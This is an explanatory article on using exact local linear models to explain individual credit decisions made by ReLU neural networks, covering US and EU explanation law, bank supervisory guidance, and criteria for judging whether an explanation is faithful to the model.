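# Explaining individual decisions of deep ReLU networks with exact local linear models

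## ReLU networks and why their individual predictions are hard to explain

A ReLU network is a kind of neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on past examples until the outputs fit them. ReLU is short for rectified linear unit, the simple function that the network applies at each intermediate step. Engineers use ReLU networks to recognise images, to process text and, less often, to make decisions about people from rows of figures, such as whether to grant a loan or block a card payment. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why, and the lender may have to answer. The network's calculation involves too much arithmetic to serve as an explanation. Near almost any input, however, it is exactly equivalent to one short linear formula, which the lender can offer as an explanation of the decision.

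### From an application to a score

A lender describes each applicant by numbers called features, such as income, debts, and years at the present address. The simplest way to turn them into a decision is to multiply each feature by a number called its weight, then add up the results and a constant called the bias (which has nothing to do with prejudice). The total is the score. Logistic regression, the traditional statistical model for credit, bases its decision on this score alone.

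The score s is the log-odds of repayment. If p is the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, then s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 means even odds, a score of 2 means a probability of about 0.88, and a score of −1 means about 0.27. In this example, the lender approves the loan when the score is zero or more. A real lender would want much better odds than even, but raising the threshold has the same effect on decisions as lowering the bias, so the threshold can stay at zero.

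A neural network adds layers of small calculations, called hidden units, between the features and the score. Each unit in the first layer computes z, its own weighted sum of the features plus its own bias. It then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which gives z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is on when its z is positive and off otherwise. Units in each later layer do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) uses this setup, with log-odds as the score for yes-or-no outcomes. During training, the computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the error on past loans.

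Without the ReLU step, extra layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With it, a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, traces this result to a theorem by Leshno, which holds for any continuous activation function that is not a polynomial.

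One hidden unit is enough to show what the function does. Suppose a lender looks at a single feature, x, the number of years since the applicant first opened a bank account. The hidden unit computes z = x − 4, and the score is 0.5 × max(0, x − 4) − 1. For anyone with an account younger than four years the unit is off and the score is −1, whatever the exact age. Past four years the unit is on, and the score becomes 0.5x − 3, which reaches zero at six years. The graph is a flat line and a rising line, joined at a bend. Now add a second unit, max(0, x − 12), and give it an output weight of −0.5. It puts in a second bend, after which further years make no difference:

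| Account age x | Units that are on | Score | Effect of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 4 years | none | −1 | none |
| 4 to 12 years | the first | 0.5x − 3 | adds 0.5 |
| over 12 years | both | 3 | none |

Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear. With several features, the pieces are flat-sided regions of the space of possible applicants, each with its own linear formula. Berzal gives a lower bound, due to Guido Montúfar, on the number of regions that a network of a given shape can produce with suitable weights. With two features, a single layer of twenty hidden units can cut the space into at most 211 regions. Two layers of ten units can produce at least 1,400, and adding a third layer of ten raises this lower bound to 35,000. A trained network need not use all of this capacity. Sudjianto and colleagues observe that far fewer patterns of on and off units occur in the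 training data than the theory permits.

For any one applicant, each unit is either on or off. Once those settings are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the applicant's features, called a local linear model. Anyone with the network's weights can compute this sum exactly without understanding the rest of the network.

### Why publishing the weights is not enough

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity in algorithms, with credit scoring among the examples. First, a company may keep its algorithm secret, to protect its business or to stop people gaming it. Second, the code may be open to inspection, but most people cannot read it. Third, machine learning itself produces opacity, because it computes over a great many quantities at once, in a way that does not match how people reason and attach meanings to things.

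Disclosure removes secrecy, and education or an expert adviser can make up for a lack of expertise, but these remedies do little about the mismatch, as parameter counts show. German Credit, one of 14 loan-default datasets benchmarked in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 variables each. If each variable is treated as one number, a logistic regression on that data has 21 parameters, few enough for a loan officer to read on one page. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which is small by present standards, has 12,301.

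Suppose the lender publishes all 12,301 parameters, and a rejected applicant hires a statistician to find out how income affected the score. Income feeds into 100 units in the first layer, and each of those feeds into 100 in the second, so 10,000 separate paths lead from income to the score. The contribution of a path is the product of the three weights along it, and the path counts only if both units on it are on. Whether they are on also depends on the applicant's other 19 features. Some paths raise the score and others lower it, so the statistician can't read the effect of income from any single weight. The hidden units don't help either, because they compute whatever sums happened to reduce the error in training and don't come with names like "stability of employment".

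The statistician could print out all 12,100 multiplications behind this applicant's score. The printout would be a complete and correct account of the calculation, but it would be no use to the applicant. The applicant needs that information in a form that a person can understand and that is still accurate about the calculation.

### One decision or the whole model

How hard it is to explain a ReLU network depends on whether the explanation is global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across everyone it might assess, such as which features matter most overall or whether a higher income ever lowers the score. A bank's validation team needs this before the model goes into use. A local explanation covers a single prediction, and is what a rejected applicant asks for.

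The bank's existing global explanation can be wrong for an individual applicant. In the account-age example, suppose three applicants have accounts that are 2, 8 and 15 years old. One more year would raise their scores by 0, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The average gain is about 0.17, which summarizes the group fairly but doesn't match any of the three applicants. Similarly, "older accounts score higher" is true of the model as a whole, but the applicant with the two-year-old account could wait another year and see no change.

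Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, explaining one prediction is much easier than explaining the whole network. An applicant falls in one region, so explaining the decision about them requires only that region's formula. Explaining the whole network by its formulas would require examining perhaps thousands of regions and describing how they fit together.

Researchers also distinguish explanations by where they come from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that its own parameters serve as the explanation, as with the 21 numbers of the logistic regression. Some researchers think lenders should use only such models for decisions this important. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that examines the trained model and often approximates it. The best-known methods for explaining single predictions are LIME and SHAP. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction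 via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) describes both as giving each feature an importance score for the prediction. LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory, and Baesens and colleagues note that it has become popular in the credit industry.

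Sudjianto and colleagues distrust such methods, which in their view often rest on crude assumptions and give results that are not fully reliable. They present the local linear model as a way to give ReLU networks intrinsic interpretability, which post hoc methods do without. This seems half right. The formula for one applicant comes from the network's own weights and is exact within its region, which LIME cannot guarantee. But a network made of thousands of such formulas is not simple, and nobody can take it in at a glance as they can a scorecard (a table that awards points for each answer on the application).

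### Where neural networks decide about people

Most lenders do not use ReLU networks to decide on loans. Between May and August 2025, European banking supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that these banks mainly used models based on decision trees for both purposes, and neural networks mainly for detecting fraud. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The strongest versions, boosted trees, add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

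Older and simpler models remain common too. Baesens and colleagues consider boosted trees usually the most accurate, but say that only linear models could claim to be an industry standard. Esade's *AI, credit risk management and data protection* cites a European Banking Authority finding on the related task of calculating capital requirements for credit risk, where most banks that may use their own models rely on some type of regression. Neural networks may be more common among newer lenders. Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks supervisory perspectives* draws a rough contrast between traditional banks, which use logistic regressions and scorecards, and financial technology firms, which use trees, combinations of models and neural networks.

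Accuracy alone does not settle which kind of model to use. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,030 tabular datasets from many fields, compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained model with standard settings, and found that no family dominated. On credit data, neural networks have recently moved ahead, though not plain ones. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on their 14 loan-default datasets and measured each by its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3, a network pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables, averaged 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted-tree method. The lead was wider when data were scarce, at 0.700 against 0.677 with samples of 750 borrowers.

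That result matters for explaining decisions with local linear models, because TabPFN-3 is not piecewise linear. It takes in a table of past borrowers and the new applicant, and compares them through a mechanism called attention, which multiplies quantities that depend on the input. The exact formula available for a ReLU network therefore does not apply. It does not apply to boosted trees either, because their scores move in steps, so a tiny change in a feature usually does nothing but occasionally makes the score jump.

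ReLU networks have been applied to lending, at least in research. Sudjianto's team, two of whom worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, tested their method on credit risk in home loans. Baesens and colleagues see the clearest gains from neural networks in data that don't fit a plain table, such as text, networks of connected borrowers, and records that change over time. They point to PRAGMA, a model trained on banks' event histories, whose developers report strong improvements in credit scoring and fraud detection, though on internal tests rather than live lending decisions.

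Banks describe the role of their AI models as mostly advisory, whatever the model. The European Central Bank's slides *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) cover the same 13 banks. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, generally to support a human decision, though some automated small retail loans. The banks differed considerably in what they meant by keeping a human in the loop, and in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked. They also had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice.

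## Establishing what the explanation must do: accountability and the law

The European banks that had no common understanding of explainability may have had different audiences in mind. A refused applicant, a bank's validation team and a public authority can each use an explanation of a credit decision, but an explanation that helps one of them can be useless to another. The law settles part of this by specifying what explanation a lender must give the applicant.

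### Who needs the explanation

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which facts counted against her. Suppose the lender's file contains two missed payments that belong to someone with the same name. A notice that mentions payment history is enough to prompt her to check the file, and a table of weights would add little. If the file is correct and she only wants a better result next time, she needs to know what would have to change, and by how much.

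The validation team wants to know whether the model's logic makes sense before the bank relies on it. In the account-age network, the team would ask whether the bends at four and twelve years reflect how people repay or merely a shortage of old accounts in the training data. One applicant's formula isn't enough to tell, so the team would have to look at formulas from many regions and at how accurate the predictions were.

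An authority that enforces discrimination law looks for forbidden grounds, such as race or sex, and for features that stand in for them. A lender might leave an applicant's race out of the network's inputs but include her postcode. The local linear model for her case would show exactly how much weight the postcode carried, but not that the postcode tracks race. The authority can learn that only from data about who lives where and whom the lender refused.

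In 1976, Congress required US lenders to give reasons for adverse credit decisions, with both the applicant and the authority in mind. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules on consumer credit, collects the evidence for this. According to a Senate report of the time, people who learned the reasons would be able to improve their credit standing, or to correct the mistake if the lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information. Federal appeals courts added that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. That deterrent depends on the reasons being the real ones, because a lender free to choose any plausible reason from a list would have nothing to fear from having to give one.

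### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B supplies the details. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it denies the application, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the reasons or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The same duty generally arises when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms. A business with revenues above $1 million, however, has to request the reasons in writing, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give notice orally.

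The lender must give reasons that are specific and that were the principal ones for its decision. It cannot just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A ReLU network outputs only the score, so a lender that uses one must also determine why the score fell below the threshold.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. Each reason must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying. For example, if the lender denied the loan because of the age of her car, the notice must say so.

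However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt her. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. So the law requires less detail than a local linear model contains, since the model's formula gives a weight for every feature while the applicant is entitled to a few short phrases. The lender derives the notice from the formula, which the applicant may never see.

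The rule on short phrases suits a scorecard better than a network. On a scorecard, a longer residence normally earns more points, so an applicant who reads "length of residence" will guess correctly which way it counted. A ReLU network can give residence a positive weight in one region of its input space and a negative weight in another. Unless the lender has ruled this out, the applicant's guess may be wrong, and acting on it may lower her score. A lender is free to state the direction as well.

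The comments do not require a particular method for identifying the principal factors, but they describe two that are acceptable. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for that factor, either among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of one of the two.

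The comparison group can change the reasons a lender gives. People who barely pass may have ordinary incomes and unusually low debts. If so, the notice to an applicant with ordinary debts will cite her debts if the lender compares her with that group, but not if it compares her with everybody. Both notices would comply. An "accurate" reason is accurate relative to a reference point the lender chose, and the applicant cannot tell from the notice which one it was.

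A network has no separate points for each factor, so the lender must first decide what to count as the applicant's score on income, for example. Naming the features with the largest coefficients (weights) in the local linear model can give the wrong answer, as the account-age network shows. An applicant with a two-year-old account is in the flat part, where the coefficient of account age is zero. Judging by the coefficient, account age played no part in her refusal, yet it is the network's only input. She scores a full point less than people who barely passed, whose accounts are about six years old. The accepted methods compare people with each other, whereas a coefficient describes the effect of small changes around one person. The lender needs a calculation to get from coefficients to such a comparison, and must be able to defend it.

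The comments also cover decisions that a model and a person make together. If the applicant failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If she passed that stage but a loan officer then refused her, they must come from the factors the officer reviewed. If her score fell in a grey band and the officer then refused her, the notice must draw on both. For a US lender whose model only supports a human decision, even a perfect explanation of the network may therefore provide only some of the reasons.

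The local linear model is also limited by the network's inputs. If one input is a credit score that the lender bought from a credit bureau, the model cannot explain how the bureau calculated it. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the score and the key factors behind it. Under the comments, passing on those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself. If the lender refused because of overdue debts in the applicant's credit history, the notice must refer to those debts, and disclosing that the lender obtained a credit report is not enough.

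### What still binds after the changes of 2025 and 2026

For three years, lenders also had the CFPB's view of how the law applies to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use algorithms that are too complex to yield specific reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. It added in an endnote that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that a lender relying on them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking a reason on the sample form if it was not the specific, accurate reason.

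Both circulars are gone. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists them among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025.

The circulars interpreted duties that exist without them, so less has changed for lenders than this suggests. The statute still requires lenders to give reasons, the regulation requires those reasons to be specific and principal, and the comments require them to describe the factors actually scored. None of these texts contains an exception for complicated technology. The warning about forms also has a basis in the regulation's appendix. The CFPB's sample notice has a checklist of reasons, such as an insufficient number of credit references, and a comment on the appendix provides that a lender does not comply by ticking the entry closest to the true reason.

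The endnote is the most important loss, because no federal text now explicitly requires lenders to check an approximate explanation against the model, although it is hard to see how else a lender could know that its reasons are accurate. Private bodies have filled some of the gap. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, treats the duty to give specific and accurate reasons as applying to machine learning models and advises lenders to validate each explanation technique in the setting where they use it. An exact local linear model makes this validation easier because its formula has no approximation error to measure, but the step from the formula to a ranking of reasons still needs checking.

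The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the final rule of 22 April took effect on 21 July and covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but not adverse action notices. Disparate impact is liability for a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act does not recognise this liability. A second rule, of 1 May, removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small business loans.

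So the applicant still has a right to reasons, but the same information is less useful to an authority. Suppose an examiner finds that a network gives a large negative coefficient to a feature found mostly among one ethnic group. Under the effects test, that finding could have started a case. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency has told Congress it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Because nobody chose the coefficient, it would hardly count as such evidence.

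These changes may not last. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects to all three in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups, whose lawyers include NCLC, challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Federal Reserve is also still concerned about proxies. It has warned that rent and employment records used in lending can serve as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

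States can require more than the federal rules do. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks there will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused customer all the data that the AI used, and provide a way to correct errors. In the mistaken-file case, an applicant who sees every input can find the two payments that aren't hers, whether or not the lender has picked payment history as a principal reason. But she cannot tell from the data alone which errors affected the decision.

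### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors care more about whether the bank can trust its model than about what the applicant hears. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies issued new guidance on this: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13, contains the same text and also rescinds the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

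The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. Its principles apply to a ReLU network that scores loan applications, which is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies expect the principles to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

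Validating a model includes establishing its conceptual soundness. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, this means assessing and documenting the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests. A validator can examine the theory behind how some models were built, but for others the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. A ReLU network seems a clear case for these alternatives, since no economic theory explains why a hidden unit should switch on at an account age of four years.

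Local linear models could supply such a measure. A validator could list the regions that contain most of the applicants and look for implausible coefficients, such as one that lowers the score as income rises. The guidance doesn't mention this or any other technique, and it sets no standard for the result. It treats interpretability as one kind of evidence among several. It also says that the bank should compare predictions with what borrowers did, keep monitoring the model in use, and submit it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. The same principles cover models that a bank buys, even when the vendor withholds the code. Computing a local linear model requires the weights, which such a vendor may also withhold.

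The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. A lender may therefore break no law by never examining its network's logic, whereas the notice rules legally require it to send reasons to an applicant it refuses.

In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The notice is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), after the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence in general. The framework covers credit decisions, and explainability is one factor a bank may weigh when it classifies a use by risk (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The OCC observes that a complex, opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome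 or detect something unlawful, but that the bank's legal obligations stay the same. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, though banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

### What European law adds

The main relevant law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is a decision necessary for a contract, but the person may then demand human intervention, state her point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

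Lawyers argued for years about what those words require, and about when a decision is solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the second question in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA had given a bank a probability of repayment, and the bank decided on the loan. The court held that computing the probability is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee sign refusals that a score has in effect determined.

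The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of "the logic involved" in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025; C-203/22). An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already found that the firm failed to provide meaningful information, and the Court of Justice had to decide what the firm must now do. It held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data were used in the decision and how.

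Communicating an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to the person concerned. A lender therefore could not meet the requirement just by publishing the network's 12,301 parameters. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. The lender could easily tell the applicant with the two-year-old account that she would have received the loan if her account had been at least six years old.

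A US lender need not describe how a factor counted, whereas a European one must make clear how it used the data. The coefficients of a local linear model show this precisely, but a customer who receives a list of twenty decimals may understand the decision no better than one who receives the algorithm. Her own formula also would not always supply the kind of statement that the court suggested. For the two-year-old account, the formula is flat, so no change within its region would alter the decision. The lender has to look outside the region to find that six years would have been enough.

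Firms often object that explanations would give away trade secrets. The court ruled that a firm that wants to withhold information on these grounds must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides to settle the matter. A national law may not automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but those that detect financial fraud are exempt. The decision need not be solely automated, so the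 article also covers cases in which a loan officer uses a score but makes the actual decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems on that list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical force in credit before December 2027.

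### Medicine relies more on performance

Regulators of medical software put less weight on explaining individual outputs. In *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance. They ask for its logic only "when available", so a manufacturer that can't describe it can still follow these principles.

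American law does reward explanation in one case. Software that advises doctors can fall outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis of its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, whatever explanation comes with it. A doctor's ability to check the reasoning can therefore replace the regulator's review of the device, but when nobody can check the reasoning, the software has to be judged on evidence of its performance.

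### The case for trusting performance over explanation

Some philosophers and physicians think the medical approach is right and should be used much more widely. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that lithium stabilises mood for reasons that remain uncertain. Doctors were right to prescribe these drugs because there was good evidence that they helped. Meanwhile, trials have often shown that treatments with a persuasive theory behind them were useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, it is a mistake to give up accuracy for a system whose reasoning we can follow. Patients instead need evidence that a system performs a well-defined task reliably.

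The argument also applies fairly well to lending. Suppose that, among 10,000 applicants who would all repay, an opaque model wrongly refuses 500 and an easily explained one wrongly refuses 600. A lender that chooses the second model gives every refused applicant a better explanation, but it wrongly refuses 100 more people, most of whom would presumably prefer a loan to a better explanation.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) criticises the explanations themselves. Many programs that read X-rays produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. The map shows which areas mattered but not what the program responded to in them. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the lung will tend to assume that the program responded to the same feature a doctor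 would, and so trust the result more than the map justifies. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that such methods can help developers understand a model in general, but they consider them unreliable for individual decisions and would put the effort into rigorous testing on varied groups of patients.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that came close to testing whether a simple and exact explanation would avoid this problem. People recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Everyone who saw the same apartment received the same prediction, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The first experiment, with 1,250 people, also included a group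 with no model. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it, but they did not follow its advice more closely. The model made a large mistake on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting such mistakes than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them.

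This is the most troubling evidence for anyone who plans to explain decisions with local linear models, because the participants saw what such a model provides: a short linear formula with its true coefficients, rather than a heat map or an approximation. They were laypeople with little at stake. Loan officers might do better, but that would need to be shown.

London's argument is strongest on whether to use a model at all, and weaker on what the lender owes a particular person. A network with an excellent record will still refuse an applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payments, and statistics about its average accuracy will not help her discover the mistake. A model can also be accurate because it relies on an unlawful ground, and that reliance would improve its validation results.

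Lending also differs from medicine in which outcomes can be observed. A doctor who gives a drug can see whether the patient recovers. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but seldom whether those it refused would have. This makes the 500 wrongly refused applicants in the example above very hard to count in practice. Validated performance is therefore least informative about the people who receive adverse action notices, so it is a poor substitute for giving them reasons they can dispute.

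Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is weaker for a table of named features than for an X-ray, because a coefficient for income identifies what the network responded to. But an applicant may still read too much into that coefficient and conclude that a higher salary will get her the loan, when the higher salary would move her into another region, where the network uses a different formula.

The apartment experiments bear mainly on the bank's own staff. Their participants had to decide when to overrule a model, as a loan officer does with a recommendation. An applicant, by contrast, has to spot an incorrect fact about herself, and she knows those facts better than anyone. Nothing in the results suggests that four short reasons would make her worse at this. If anything, information overload is an argument for the CFPB's advice to keep the list short. A bank that intends to show coefficients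 to its loan officers has more reason to worry. It could test the effect by giving some officers the formula and others only the score, including applications where the network is known to be wrong, and comparing how many of those errors each group catches.

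## Choosing a standard for a faithful explanation

US law requires the reasons in an adverse action notice to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored, but it does not define accuracy for a neural network. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports how the model produced its output, though they agree on little else about what faithfulness means. An explanation may give the right score but the wrong effect of income, or it may describe the effects of small input changes perfectly and large ones badly. Whether it counts as faithful depends on which of these the lender measures.

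### Convincing is not the same as faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Suppose a lender trains a program to write refusal letters by imitating its loan officers' past letters. The account-age network refuses an applicant, and the program writes that her debts are too high for her income. Lenders often refuse people for that reason, so she will probably believe it. But the explanation is false, because the network's only input is the age of her account.

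An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights words to explain each decision. When the classifier is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when it is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust decisions with highlighted punctuation, so they make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. In the apartment-price experiments, by contrast, seeing the model's true coefficients made people worse at catching its errors.

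Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation was right would not need it. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Lenders, for example, have an incentive to give a believable reason over a strange but true one, because believable reasons draw fewer complaints.

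### Exactness and consistency

A local linear model is a formula, so we can ask whether it equals the network. We write s(x) for the network's score and g(x) for the explanation's formula. The weakest requirement is that g(x) = s(x) at the applicant's own values. The applicant with a two-year-old account scores −1. The formulas x − 3 and 3 − 2x both give −1 at two years, but with each extra year the score rises under the first and falls under the second. Matching the score at one point therefore does not show how account age affects it.

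A stronger requirement is that g(z) = s(z) for every input z in her activation region, the set of inputs that turn on exactly the same hidden units as hers. Only one linear formula can meet this requirement, because two linear formulas that agree throughout a solid region agree everywhere. For this applicant, that formula is the constant −1.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines two standards for explanations, exactness and consistency. Its method, OpenBox, replaces a network with a collection of linear formulas, each paired with the region of inputs where it applies. Exactness means that this collection is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistency means that similar cases receive similar explanations. Because exactness requires both the formulas and their regions, a lender that gives an applicant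 the formula for her case without its region has not given her an exact explanation.

Chu and colleagues measured consistency on 600 test images from each of two sets of clothing pictures. They found each image's nearest neighbour and compared the two lists of coefficients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The similarity was 1 for about half of the images, most of which shared a region with their neighbour. Exact explanations are therefore not always perfectly consistent, though LIME scored lower throughout.

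The two requirements can conflict. Applicants with accounts of 3.9 and 4.1 years have nearly the same scores, −1 and −0.95, but another year adds nothing to the first applicant's score under her formula and 0.5 to the second's. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume a model reasons similarly whenever it gives similar inputs similar outputs. Under that assumption, the exact coefficients are unfaithful at every bend in a ReLU network. The assumption seems wrong here, because the network's slope does change at four years. An explanation that attributed every refusal to low income would be consistent but usually false.

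Consistency still matters to the people who receive explanations. Two neighbours who compare letters will be puzzled if theirs differ for no visible reason, and a lender may want to tell them about the bend in the network's function. But consistency is separate from faithfulness, and a lender that smooths its explanations to make them consistent gives up some accuracy about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree, for example by identifying the parts of the input space where an explanation is reliable. A local linear model gives the network's score exactly within its region, so their doubt does not apply to it there. The match is not guaranteed elsewhere in the input space.

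### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant who plans to reapply cares about inputs other than her current one, some of them far outside its region. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the exact formula for each input and reproduce every prediction without error. They say a developer can then adjust any feature value and calculate the precise change in the output, which is true only while the adjusted input stays in the same region. For the two-year-old account, the exact formula predicts a score of −1 after five more years, but the network would give 0.5 and approve the loan.

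Infidelity measures this kind of error, so lower values are better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published criteria, including infidelity, in a common form. Let φ be the explanation's list of effects per unit of each feature, and d a change in the applicant's inputs. Infidelity is the average of (s(x + d) − s(x) − φ·d)² over a chosen set of changes, where φ·d is the change in score predicted from the explanation.

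Suppose the lender tests the two-year-old account with one extra year and with five, and weights them equally:

| Claimed effect per year | Predicted gain, 1 year | Predicted gain, 5 years | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the exact coefficient) | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.045 |
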